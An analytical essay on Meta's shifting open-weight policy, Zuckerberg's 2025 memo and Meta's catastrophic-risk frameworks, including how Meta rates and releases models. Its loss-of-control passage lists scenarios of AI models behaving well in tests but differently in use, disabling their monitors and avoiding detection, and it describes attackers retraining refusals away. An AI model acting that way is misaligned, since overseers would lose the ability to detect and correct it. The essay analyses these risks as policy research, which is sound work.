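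In the second safety case, Meta trained Llama 2 in four sizes but published only three, with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. Meta explained in its technical paper that it was delaying the 34-billion version because it had not had time for enough red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. The delay can hardly have kept a dangerous ability from the public, because the largest and most capable version was already available. In August 2023 Meta published Code Llama, a set of programming models built on Llama 2 that included a 34-billion version. To its credit, Meta was willing to hold back a model when its testing was incomplete, but the episode doesn't show that it had found one too dangerous to release.

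In July 2024, days before Zuckerberg published the letter, Meta told Axios it would not offer its upcoming multimodal Llama models in the EU because regulation there was unpredictable. Its main concern was whether privacy law allowed it to train on Europeans' data. It wrote the exclusion into the terms for Llama 3.2 that September and kept it for Llama 4. People elsewhere could download the same files, so the exclusion did nothing to prevent misuse. Meta used it to limit its legal exposure, and perhaps to pressure European regulators.

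Meta's reason for withholding Movie Gen, which makes short videos with sound from a written description, is less clear. Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, wrote that the company was not ready to offer it as a product because it was still expensive and slow. That explains why Meta did not put it into Instagram, but not why it kept the weights private, since it had released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which was also expensive to run. Meta told Reuters that it was unlikely to open the model to developers and that it considered the risks of each model individually, but it would not discuss its assessment of this one. Meta may have feared deepfakes or wanted to protect the model's commercial value.

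None of these four was Meta's leading language model. Voicebox and Movie Gen were specialised tools for sound and video, the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 was a mid-sized version, and Meta published the multimodal Llamas outside Europe. In the two remaining cases, Meta came closer to withholding a leading model.

Meta restricted the first LLaMA, then its best language model, to approved researchers. Zuckerberg told Fridman that getting safety right was very important and that Meta had put off deciding whether to allow commercial use. This release is the nearest precedent for the caution in the memo, but after the weights leaked, Meta released the next generation more openly.

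By April 2025, Meta had announced but not released Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, with more than two trillion weights. Zuckerberg told Patel that month that it would be Meta's first model "sort of at the frontier", although Meta had already presented Llama 3.1 405B that way in July 2024. Because of Behemoth's size, Meta had needed to build new infrastructure to finish training it, and Zuckerberg was trying to work out how an ordinary developer could use it. He thought Meta might distil it into smaller models, which could keep perhaps 90 or 95% of its intelligence at a tenth of the size.

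He described this as a practical problem and did not suggest that Behemoth was dangerous or that Meta meant to withhold it. But on the July earnings call, he gave the size of new models as a reason to doubt whether sharing them was worthwhile. Meta had still not released Behemoth by then. It was the first of Meta's leading language models since 2023 to stay closed for any length of time, for reasons unrelated to the safety concerns in the memo.

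## What the July 2025 memo says about open source

Zuckerberg's four sentences on openness come near the end of the memo, after his prediction that devices such as glasses would become people's main computers. The first and last sentences favour spreading AI widely, and the middle two contain the warning. Some reports quoted only the middle two, including Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat as Zuckerberg predicts "superintelligence"* (2025).

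### One sentence at a time

In the first sentence, Zuckerberg wrote that the world should share in the benefits of superintelligence "as broadly as possible". Sharing the benefits does not require open weights, or even access to the model. For example, patients would benefit if a company used superintelligence to design a better drug.

In the 2024 letter, Zuckerberg had also wanted to spread the benefits of AI, but through open source. In a passage that Nolan quotes, he wrote that open source would ensure that more people had access to them. In the memo, he mentioned only one means of delivery, Meta's own products, which billions of people use. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Meta later argued that it reached more people than its rivals by building AI into its free apps, WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram.

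In the second sentence, Zuckerberg warns that superintelligence "will raise novel safety concerns". He wrote "will" rather than "may", so he was fairly sure of it, but he did not name any specific danger. The omission matters because keeping the weights private helps with some dangers much more than others. If Meta keeps the weights, it can refuse requests from a stranger trying to make a weapon and close the account, but a model that nobody can control would be dangerous even on Meta's own servers.

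The risk Nolan cited comes from later in the memo, where Zuckerberg wrote that AI might become "a force focused on replacing large swaths of society". But Zuckerberg was describing a choice about what to use AI for, and a company can replace workers with a closed model as easily as with an open one.

A likelier candidate is in the memo's first lines, where Zuckerberg reported "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". A system that improves itself might become dangerous faster than its developer can test it. However, Zuckerberg treated self-improvement as good news and did not connect it with safety. According to Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), he told investors later that day that self-improvement was a very important area of research, because a system smarter than people could not learn only from people. In his modest example, teams at Meta had adapted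 Llama 4 to build agents that could help improve Facebook's algorithm, so far in low volume. Meta had already published Llama 4's weights, so outsiders could build agents on the same model.

Zuckerberg did not define superintelligence in the memo either. He opened the earnings call with nearly the same words but added a definition, "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way". Taken literally, this definition would trigger caution too late. A model could be better than any biologist at designing a virus and still not count as superintelligent, because it was worse than a good novelist at plotting a book.

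He probably did not mean it so strictly. Later in the call he spoke of "really strong AI or Superintelligence or whatever you want to call it", and he expected it to affect all of Meta's systems within a few years. He said the fastest forecasts of AI progress had so far been the most accurate. So he may well have expected the new concerns to arise soon, but he did not say how an outsider could tell when they had.

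Only the third sentence describes how Meta would act. The company would need to be "rigorous about mitigating these risks", which applies to closed models as much as open ones, and "careful about what we choose to open source". It is unclear from "we" whether Zuckerberg, the head of the new lab or a safety team would choose. He was clearer in August 2026, when he said, according to Axios, that Meta's independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether models met them.

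The sentence is also unclear about which models need the care. Zuckerberg may have meant that Meta would be careful once it had something close to superintelligence, in which case the memo gave developers no reason to worry about the next Llama. Or he may have meant every model from then on, in which case Meta could cite the memo to withhold a fairly ordinary one.

Only a reckless release would clearly break the promise to be careful, and outsiders would need to know what Meta had tested to recognise one. Meta could publish a powerful model after a month of tests, or never publish another model, and describe either choice as careful. Risk thresholds that Meta published in February 2025 could have defined "careful" more precisely, but Zuckerberg did not refer to them.

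In the fourth sentence, which begins with "Still", Zuckerberg returned to the case for wide access, writing that building a free society required Meta to aim to "empower people as much as possible". He thereby conceded that caution has drawbacks, but he did not explain what Meta should do when safety and empowerment conflict.

### Where the letter and the memo disagree

In the 2024 letter, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta was "committed to open source AI" and that Llama would have to stay competitive and open "generation after generation" to become the industry standard. The first statement doesn't specify which models Meta would open or for how long. The second describes what Llama needed to succeed, so it is closer to a plan than a promise. Since neither statement mentions superintelligence and the memo doesn't mention Llama, Meta could have published every future Llama and withheld a superintelligence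 without contradicting the letter or the memo.

On the July call, Zuckerberg said Meta was making good progress towards Llama 4.1 and 4.2, and was working in parallel on a next generation of models that would "push the frontier" within about a year. He did not say whether the new generation would be open or called Llama. When Meta closed Muse Spark in April 2026, it could therefore point out that the 2024 letter's statements about successive generations referred to a different family of models.

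The letter and the memo do conflict in their reasoning about whether to release more dangerous models openly. In the letter, Zuckerberg considered openness safer even in extreme scenarios, and more important as new kinds of harm became possible. He named no level of capability at which this would stop being true. In the memo, he gave new dangers as a reason to be careful about openness, which could mean withholding a more dangerous model.

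The July 2025 memo says that superintelligence will raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta will need to be "careful about what we choose to open source." This doesn't break a promise, because the 2024 letter never committed Meta to releasing every model. But the letter argued that open source makes AI safer by letting outsiders scrutinize it, and it applied that argument even to catastrophic risks. The memo doesn't explain why safety concerns about superintelligence would instead be a reason for caution about open-sourcing.

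In the memo, Zuckerberg did not explain why superintelligence would be an exception to his earlier view that openness is usually safer. He may still have held that view and only wanted to check each case. The wording allows this, because someone can be careful about a release without believing that it is dangerous.

In the essay Meta published in August 2026, Zuckerberg returned to the letter's view that wide access makes people safer and applied it to superintelligence. In September, he criticised labs for training more advanced models and "not even releasing them", which he called "quite dangerous", according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is 'quite dangerous'*.

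Kitson contrasted that remark with Meta's decision to keep Muse Wonder proprietary. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because Zuckerberg was complaining about models that labs had not released in any form, whereas Meta had launched Muse Wonder, though as a closed model. But Zuckerberg still had not explained why superintelligence had seemed to call for more caution in 2025.

### What Zuckerberg told investors the same day

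On the call with investors, Zuckerberg gave more reasons than he had in the memo. JPMorgan analyst Doug Anmuth asked how Zuckerberg's thinking about open source had changed as Meta pursued superintelligence and sought greater returns on its infrastructure. Meta expected to spend between $66 billion and $72 billion on capital projects in 2025, about $30 billion more than in 2024.

Zuckerberg replied that his thinking had not particularly changed, since Meta had always kept some models back, and that he expected it to keep sharing "leading open source models". He said some models were becoming too big for many other people to use practically, so Meta would have to "wrestle with" whether sharing them was useful or was "primarily helping competitors". He also said that approaching "real superintelligence" would raise "a whole different set of safety concerns", and referred to the memo on this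 point. He concluded that Meta would remain a leader in open source and continue to withhold some of its work. He did not explain how openness affected the returns that Anmuth had asked about.

The argument about size is also about competition, because a model's size affects who can use it. Releasing a model that runs on a laptop helps students as well as Google, while releasing one that needs a data center mainly helps companies that own data centers, many of which compete with Meta.

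The argument doesn't account for two ways small developers can benefit from a huge model. They can pay a cloud company to run it, as Meta suggested for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. Someone can also use it to train smaller models that run on ordinary machines, which Zuckerberg had considered doing with Behemoth.

Meta later showed that a very large model can still be worth sharing. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights, about twice as many as Llama 3.1 405B, and Meta listed seven outside platforms offering it on release day. The model uses only 42 billion of its weights for each token, so it needs far less computation than its size suggests, although the machines running it must still hold all the weights in memory. Behemoth was more than twice the size of Muse Spark Open, so size could still be a reason to withhold some models.

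The remark about competitors departs from the 2024 letter more directly than anything in the memo does. In the letter, Zuckerberg wrote that people who asked whether he was worried about giving up a technical advantage were missing the big picture, but a year later he raised that worry himself. Engadget quoted both statements and called the later one "notably different".

Zuckerberg had some reason to change his mind. Siegler argued in *Open Source AI was the Path Forward* that open release may have hurt Meta by letting other developers distil Llama, perhaps into models better than Llama. He thought DeepSeek might have done this. He also wrote that Meta had apparently asked partners to help pay for Llama's development, but none were willing because they could get the model for free.

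Siegler wrote before the memo, after press reports that leaders of Meta's new lab had discussed dropping Behemoth in favour of a closed model. He quoted a Meta spokesperson as saying that the company's position on open source was "unchanged", a statement Meta also gave to TechCrunch. The spokesperson said that Meta planned to keep releasing leading open models, had never released everything, and expected to "continue training a mix of open and closed models".

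The statement closely resembles Zuckerberg's answer on the call but leaves out safety. It also suggests that Meta may decide whether a model will be open before training it. If so, the decision can't depend on tests of the finished model, though it could depend on a forecast of its capabilities.

Meta gave four reasons for withholding models in July 2025, and Zuckerberg mentioned only one of them in the memo.

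| Reason for withholding models | 2024 letter | 2025 memo | Earnings call | Spokesperson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta has never released everything | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Given | Given |
| Some models are too large for most people to use | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Given | Not mentioned |
| A release may mainly help competitors | Rejected | Not mentioned | Given | Not mentioned |
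| More powerful AI brings new dangers | Used as an argument for openness | Given | Given | Not mentioned |

Anyone who read only the memo would have thought that safety was Meta's only reason for caution. The difference could be innocent, since Anmuth had asked about returns and Zuckerberg had written the memo to describe a vision. But the commercial reasons could apply sooner, because Meta might have a model that was too useful to its competitors years before it had a superintelligence.

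### Reversal or continuity

Much of the press thought Meta was reversing its policy. Axios wrote that the pursuit of superintelligence could lead Meta to play down its open-source strategy. The Decoder, an AI news site, wrote that Meta did not seem to be planning to release its most advanced AI to the public. Two other articles went beyond what Zuckerberg had written. SiliconANGLE's *Zuckerberg outlines Meta's vision for AI superintelligence* (2025) stated as fact that he would keep superintelligence proprietary, and Tom's Guide's *Zuckerberg reveals Meta's AI superintelligence breakthrough* attributed to him a decision to "no longer release" Meta's most advanced models.

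In *A Personal Read of 'Personal Superintelligence'*, Siegler summed up the passage as "Bye bye open source". He thought Meta would keep publishing some models but had stopped opening its cutting-edge work. He also doubted that safety was the motive, because much of the industry had objected on safety grounds when Meta started publishing Llama, and Meta went ahead anyway.

The best evidence for a reversal is Zuckerberg's new concern about competitors and Meta's actions over the following year. In December, Bloomberg's *Inside Meta's Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) reported that he was shifting the company's focus to a model that customers would pay to use. According to people familiar with the plans, Meta might keep it closed. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark without releasing its weights, and Axios reported that some of Meta's largest new models would also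 remain proprietary. Alibaba had recently kept its most powerful Qwen models closed too, which suggests that ordinary competition can lead a company to this decision.

Before the memo came out, Siegler also suspected that Meta would end up keeping its cutting-edge models closed and selectively publishing older and smaller ones. The Muse releases by October 2026 fit this description well.

This reading treats the memo as the announcement of a decision, but Zuckerberg did not write that Meta would close any model. The open releases of August and October 2026 also contradict a literal reading of Siegler's "bye bye." Meta's later behaviour is limited evidence of what Zuckerberg intended in July 2025, because he may have decided to keep the best models closed only months later, when Meta was preparing to sell one.

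Meta says its policy did not change. Zuckerberg's earlier interviews support this, because he had said since 2023 that a much more capable model might have to stay closed, and Meta had already withheld several models. Meta's return to open weights in 2026 also supports it. When Meta released Muse Spark Open, it described open-weight models as part of how it brings the benefits of "personal superintelligence" to everyone, which is the aim stated in the memo's first sentence.

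The most persuasive version of this defence is that Meta kept the same rule while its circumstances changed. On this view, Meta had always published models when it considered this safe and useful to the company, and by 2025 some of its models were larger, more valuable to competitors or closer to being dangerous. This fits Zuckerberg's comments on the call, where he said his thinking had not changed much and then listed trends that might lead to different decisions.

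But almost any company that publishes anything can truthfully say that it has never published everything, even after it starts withholding its most important work. Meta published the weights of its leading language models from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, but by October 2026 it was keeping the weights of its best model private.

Meta's promise of "leading open source models" is similarly ambiguous. It could mean open models that are among the best in the world, as Llama 3.1 405B was in July 2024, or models that lead only among open ones. When Meta introduced Muse Spark Open as the most capable American open-weight model to date, it already had a better model that was not available for download.

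## The rules that decide which models are released

Meta already had a written policy on when to hold a model back when Zuckerberg promised in the 2025 memo to be careful about what the company open-sourced. It published version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025, as it had promised in Seoul the year before, and has since replaced that version twice. The policies cover only catastrophic risks from Meta's most advanced models, but for those risks they come much closer than the memo to a test that an outsider could apply.

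The scope of the policy's first version was unclear. In the introduction, Meta applied it to models that match or exceed the most capable existing models, but in the glossary only to models that exceed them. Under the glossary's definition, a developer whose models were all slightly behind its competitors' would never have had to use the policy.

### From a catastrophe to a rating

Meta began with the disasters it wanted to prevent and worked backwards to the models that might cause them. The first version lists six catastrophic outcomes, three involving hacking or fraud and three involving chemical or biological weapons. In one, software breaks into a well-defended corporate network from start to finish without human help. In another, small groups with low or moderate skill become able to make known weapons of medium impact.

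An outcome had to meet four criteria to make the list. Meta had to identify a plausible path to it, including at least one scenario the company could simulate. The harm had to be devastating and large in scale, and it had to take effect immediately or be impossible to remedy. It also had to be "net new", meaning that nobody could already cause it at that scale, for that cost or with that kind of attacker using existing tools and resources. For example, criminals already run online romance scams, so another one would not be net new, but automating thousands of them at a fraction of the current cost might be.

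For each outcome, Meta wrote one or more threat scenarios, which describe how someone might bring it about. In the scam scenario, a model wins the victims' trust, works across several platforms and moves the money, all for much less than such services cost on the black market. Meta first tests whether a model has the abilities a scenario requires, such as planning many steps ahead. If it does, Meta then tests how much the model would help someone carry out the scenario, and rates the model at one of three levels.

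| Rating in February 2025 | What the model does | What Meta does |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Gives no significant uplift towards a threat scenario | Release it |
| High | Gives significant uplift, but not enough to carry out a scenario | Do not release it; limit access to a core research team |
| Critical | Uniquely enables a scenario, in a way Meta can't mitigate in the planned deployment | Stop development; limit access to a few experts |

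A high rating was not necessarily final, because Meta was supposed to add safeguards to bring the risk down to moderate.

A model could be rated critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur without that particular model. If two companies had models that could each enable the same scenario, neither model would be critical under this definition, however much damage an attacker could do with it.

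Even a model that uniquely enabled a scenario might not be rated critical. Meta would pause development and check whether any other barrier to the catastrophe remained. If it found one, it would add it to the framework as a new scenario and rate the model again, possibly as high instead. There is some sense in this, since a person who can complete one essential step of an attack may still fail at the next, but it let Meta change the standard after a model had already met it.

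In the same document, Meta gave its plainest written statement of its plans for openness: in line with the framework's processes, "we intend to continue to openly release models to the ecosystem". It argued that publishing weights helps people understand and trust a model, and lets outside experts check Meta's assessment of the risks. This was an intention rather than a promise, but it made open release the normal outcome for a model that passed. So almost six months before the memo, Meta had said that it planned to keep releasing models openly but would hold back dangerous ones.

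### What changed in April 2026

The second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, is dated 7 April 2026, the day before the company launched Muse Spark as a closed model.

| Clause | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main standard | The model uniquely enables a threat scenario | The model could substantially contribute to one |
| Measure at high | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
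| Measure at critical | "Stop development" | "Develop with mitigations" |
| What "net new" compares with | Existing tools and resources | Existing tools and resources, without general-purpose AI |
| Loss of control | Not covered | Covered |
| Who approves a release | An unnamed leadership team | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Sharing weights | Meta intends to continue | A benefit, where consistent with the framework |

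The new main standard is stricter because a model "substantially contributes" to an outcome if it is a material factor, even if it is not an essential one. The change matters most at the critical level, because a high rating already depended on significant uplift. Meta now rates a model critical if continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a scenario. It can also still give that rating under the "uniquely enable" standard, for risks it can't mitigate in the planned deployment.

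Meta's measure for high-risk models changed from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations", but the underlying rule changed less than these labels suggest. In both versions, Meta has to bring a high-risk model down to moderate risk before releasing it, and has to find adequate safeguards before continuing with a critical one. The second version also requires Meta to validate those safeguards. By default, Meta used to plan on holding a high-risk model back, and now plans on going ahead with protections.

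The rules are looser in two details, though. Meta no longer limits a high-risk model to a core research team and promises only "heightened access controls". At the critical level, the table of thresholds lets development continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", while the text below the table requires Meta to reduce them to moderate or lower.

Meta also revised the scenarios. In 2025, its main hacking scenario involved a target with every security update and the best available defences. In 2026, it involves a target with security typical of its kind, provided the attack would cause mass casualties or significant financial loss. This threshold is lower and more realistic, since attackers can choose a hospital or water company that has fallen behind on its updates.

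### Loss of control

In 2025, Meta said it would rather focus on the risks of hacking and of chemical and biological weapons than spread its efforts over theoretical risks that its technology might never pose. Fourteen months later, it added the risk that humans might permanently lose the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down a powerful AI system.

Meta looks for the failure of two existing controls, testing a model before deployment and monitoring it in use, rather than trying to predict what such a system would do. In one scenario, AI speeds up AI development so much that new abilities appear faster than Meta can evaluate them. In another, a model behaves well in tests but differently in use. In a third, it disables the systems that monitor it, and in a fourth, it learns to avoid detection.

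The first scenario comes closest in Meta's policies to explaining the "novel safety concerns" in the memo, which Zuckerberg opened by reporting that Meta's systems were starting to improve themselves. Meta first checks whether a model can consistently complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more. If it can, Meta tests it on research tasks typical of a senior engineer who improves AI at Meta. Faster progress in AI as a whole would also be a warning sign. Meta suggests measuring this by whether models master new benchmarks in several fields within six months of the benchmarks' publication.

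According to Meta, loss of control may be about as likely with any type of deployment, including use only inside the company. Keeping the weights private would therefore do little to prevent it. If this was the danger Zuckerberg had in mind in 2025, being careful about open source was not enough, and he should have been just as careful about what Meta trained. Open weights do make monitoring harder, because Meta can't observe a downloaded copy and has to rely on whoever runs it.

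### Weights and approvers

Meta removed its stated intention to keep releasing models openly from the second version. That version instead lists model weights, after research papers and safety reports, among the things worth sharing for transparency, and only where sharing them is consistent with the framework. The change did not rule out any release, but Meta made it one day before launching a closed model, while Zuckerberg was telling the public that the Muse family would include open ones.

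The second version also identifies who is responsible. The Chief AI Officer oversees the process, supported by the Director of Alignment and Risk, and either can approve a deployment, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. However, the Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, also runs the lab that builds the models, so he can approve launches from which he stands to gain.

Employees can report breaches of the framework anonymously, and Meta promises not to retaliate for reports made in good faith. The reports go to an internal governance team and the same two officials.

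### The same thresholds, with harder tests for open weights

Meta said in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), a post published with Muse Spark, that its standards apply equally to open models, closed models and models it offers through a paid interface. But when it tests a closed model, Meta considers attackers who can only send requests and try to trick the model into answering. When it tests open weights, it also considers attackers who can train the model further.

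Before publishing a model's weights, Meta also undertakes to train the model in the dangerous field, as an attacker might, to estimate how capable anyone could make it. As a result, the same model could receive a moderate rating as a paid service and a high one as a download. OpenAI ran this kind of test on gpt-oss in 2025, and critics had accused Meta of not doing so for Llama 3.1. If Meta opens a model that it first released as closed, it is supposed to update its public safety report.

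The tests for hacking show how a rating comes about. Meta starts with simple challenges, such as breaking into a single vulnerable machine, and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model succeeds on any one attempt with probability p, its chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^10

Meta moves on to harder tests if this figure reaches 75% in any category of challenge. For a single challenge, p needs to be only about 13%, so a fairly unreliable model can trigger the next stage. Until Meta finishes the harder tests, it provisionally rates the model high and does not deploy it as planned. The model keeps that rating if, for example, it can break through a realistic corporate network without setting off the standard alarms.

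Biology is harder to score. For a model above the moderate level, Meta wants evidence that it reliably refuses dangerous requests. Meta's example standard is safe responses to at least 80% of the questions on BioTIER, a test from the non-profit SecureBio, and to at least 40% when the questioner uses typical tricks to get around refusals. A model could meet that standard while giving unsafe answers to up to 60% of the questions that use such tricks. Meta says it may demand more of stronger models.

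These percentages matter little for open weights, because users can retrain a model to stop refusing. The filters and location blocking that Meta listed as safeguards in 2025 work only while Meta controls access to the model. Since Meta has to consider attackers who can retrain a model, it should rarely be able to lower an open model's risk from high to moderate. If Meta follows it, the policy would prevent the company from publishing the weights of almost any model that was high-risk before safeguards, although Meta has not said this so directly.

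By October 2026, Meta was using a third policy, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, which it links to the post "Developing capable models responsibly". The framework still has three risk domains and a "moderate or lower" rating, according to Riley (2026) in *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models*. When Meta released Muse Spark Open, it cited the same post to say that open weights carry their own considerations. Meta said it had therefore given the model additional safety training, and that the model met the framework's thresholds for release.

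So Meta still treats open weights as a special case and requires an open model to meet thresholds before release. In its announcement, Meta does not identify the special considerations or say whether the thresholds are stricter for a downloadable model than for a paid service. It also does not say whether it retrained Muse Spark Open the way an attacker would, which the April version required.

### Room for judgement

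Much still depends on judgement. In a 2025 footnote, Meta acknowledged that it had no definitive numbers for how much uplift was significant. Instead, experts would assess each model and senior staff would approve the result. Meta said the science of evaluation was not robust enough to supply such numbers, and its own Llama 3.1 studies support this, since the hacking study could have missed a sizeable effect. But without numbers, two honest panels could rate the same model differently, and an outsider who disagreed would have no threshold to cite.

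Meta added numerical thresholds in 2026, though it described several as illustrations that it might revise. Some are undemanding. For example, once a model can do two-hour software tasks, Meta's example criteria include a score of at least 40% on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure, and no more than 50% on a test of misaligned behaviour by agents. A model that met these criteria would not automatically pass, because Meta treats the scores as one part of a wider assessment.

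The thresholds also cover only catastrophic harms. Meta kept its voice generator Voicebox closed in 2023 because criminals might misuse it, but ordinary voice fraud would not trigger these thresholds. Neither would the synthetic abuse images that people make with altered open-weight models. Meta handles such harms through other safety processes. It defends the narrow scope by arguing that a capability can be used for good or ill, and that judging a model by its capabilities alone would exaggerate its risk and hold back useful work. This is a fair point about knowledge of biology, which is useful to doctors far more often than to terrorists. But Meta does not explain in the framework how it will treat less extreme harms from an open model.

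A third problem is the baseline for uplift studies, which Meta defines in both versions as people who have textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. This is a weaker test than the search-engine comparison in the 2024 letter, because the baseline then includes other companies' dangerous models.

The 2026 version partly corrects this. An outcome now counts as net new if people could not cause it without general-purpose AI, so Meta can't drop a danger from its list just because other models have already made it possible. In several hacking scenarios, Meta also compares an attack's cost with what it would be without frontier AI. And it no longer lists the safeguards on comparable models among the factors that inform its own. But Meta kept existing AI models in the definition of an uplift study and did not explain why. It could have removed the inconsistency by adding a second comparison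 group with no AI.

These rules cover when Meta may release a model, but none requires it to. In a note to the moderate rating, Meta reserved the right to consider "additional factors beyond those covered in this Framework", and it set no limit on what those factors could be. Meta can therefore follow every rule and still keep a safe model closed because it wants to sell it.

### The directors' new role

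In the 2026 essay, Zuckerberg wrote that it was in nobody's interest for him, or anyone else, to decide alone how superintelligence is deployed. He said Meta was therefore "implementing a governance structure" in which its independent board of directors could approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them.

This would give the board a larger role than it had in April, when the framework gave it general oversight of products and legal compliance. It would also separate the people who set the criteria from those who build the models, so Wang and his staff could no longer relax the standard on their own, though they could still misjudge a test.

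Zuckerberg did not say whether the directors would review a model before or after its release, or whether they could block one that failed. For open weights, a review after release would be of little use. The directors would also depend on Meta's staff for the test results. Zuckerberg holds most of the votes that elect the board, and he acknowledged that Meta is a founder-controlled company. He noted that the heads of other leading labs also have extensive authority over releases and encouraged them to adopt similar structures.

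It is unclear whether Meta has kept the promise. Two months after the essay, it released Muse Wonder and Muse Spark Open within three days of each other. When it announced Muse Spark Open, Meta said the model had met the required thresholds but did not mention the board or say who had approved the thresholds. The board may have approved them privately. Meta could settle the matter by publishing the criteria and the date the board approved them.

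### Four decisions about Muse

| Model | Released in 2026 | Weights | Reason for opening or withholding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | Closed | Reported beforehand: managing safety risks and protecting specifications |
| Muse Glimmer | August | Open | Openness empowers people and prevents centralization |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October | Closed | None specific to the model at launch |
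| Muse Spark Open | 15 October | Open | Spreading the benefits of AI and advancing safety research |

**Muse Spark.** Before Muse Spark launched, MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models* reported that Meta intended to publish open versions of its next models but would release closed ones first, to manage safety risks and protect their specifications. Meta's own safety findings did not suggest that Muse Spark was too dangerous to open. Meta reported strong safeguards in every category it measured and said the model lacked the autonomy to pose a loss-of-control risk.

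There is a good safety argument for this order of release. While a model runs only on Meta's computers, the company can watch how people use it and correct problems before publishing weights it can't recall. Meta monitored Muse Spark's live traffic for unexpected problems, and it later followed the same order with Muse Spark 1.2.

Zuckerberg wrote in the August essay that Meta would resume open releases now that its superintelligence lab was "up and running". This suggests a simpler explanation, that the pause had more to do with rebuilding the company's AI work than with any danger in the models.

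The August release of Muse Glimmer was an easy case because the model has only 30 billion weights. In the essay, Meta argued that open models in general empower people and prevent centralization that would harm both safety and the economy.

Glimmer probably did not count as a frontier model under the April definition. A model can qualify by using at least 10^26 calculations in training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per weight for each token, so a model of Glimmer's size would have to process more than 500 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 15 trillion. The other criterion depends on dangerous capabilities, and Glimmer, a smaller model distilled from Muse Spark, was unlikely to exceed the original's. Glimmer's release therefore shows that Meta was willing to publish weights again, but it is weak evidence of how Meta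 would treat a model near a threshold.

**Muse Wonder.** According to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), Meta sells access to the standard version through its paid interface and offers a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, to subscribers of its programming tool Muse Code. Of the four models, Muse Wonder Full came closest to crossing a threshold. Riley reported that Meta could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, reached the high-risk level for chemical and biological threats. Meta rated the model with safeguards as moderate risk or lower in all three domains.

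Meta suspected a high risk, added protections and released the model as a service, which is how the policy is meant to work for a closed model. Failing to rule out a danger is weaker evidence of risk than finding one, so Meta may have acted as a precaution, as OpenAI and Anthropic had done in 2025.

The same safeguards, which include safety training and classifiers (filters that screen requests and answers), would not justify an open release, because people who downloaded the weights could remove those safeguards. Unless further tests ruled out a high risk, Meta would have a strong reason under its own rules to keep the weights of Muse Wonder Full private.

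Meta did not give that reason publicly. On launch day, Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, reported that the company had not said whether it would publish the weights. In September, it had not said whether it would publish those of Muse Spark 1.3 either (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Wang's general explanation, that security and performance are why Meta does not usually open its most advanced technology, combines a safety reason with a commercial one. The warning in Riley's report also concerned only Muse Wonder Full, but Meta kept the weights of both versions private.

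Meta has not publicly said that it withheld any Muse model's weights because the model crossed a threshold. The thresholds may still have influenced those decisions, but outsiders can't tell whether Meta considered a model too dangerous or too valuable to release.

Releasing Muse Spark Open was the hardest of the four decisions because the model was large and its release could not be reversed. Meta wrote that it was sharing the work because "we want everyone to have access to the best models". Three days earlier, it had launched a better model without publishing the weights. Meta also argued that open-weight models help safety research across the field. It reported strong safeguards in the risk categories it had measured and promised a full evaluation report soon.

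Meta's statement that the model met the thresholds leaves open whether it needed the extra safety training to meet them. The model may have been moderate-risk even without safeguards, in which case the training was a sensible precaution and the risk would stay moderate if someone removed it. Or the model may have been high-risk until the training brought it down to moderate, which would be worrying because users can retrain the model on their own machines. The full evaluation report should make clear which is true, if Meta includes how the model performed in biology and hacking after someone had tried to train its refusals away.
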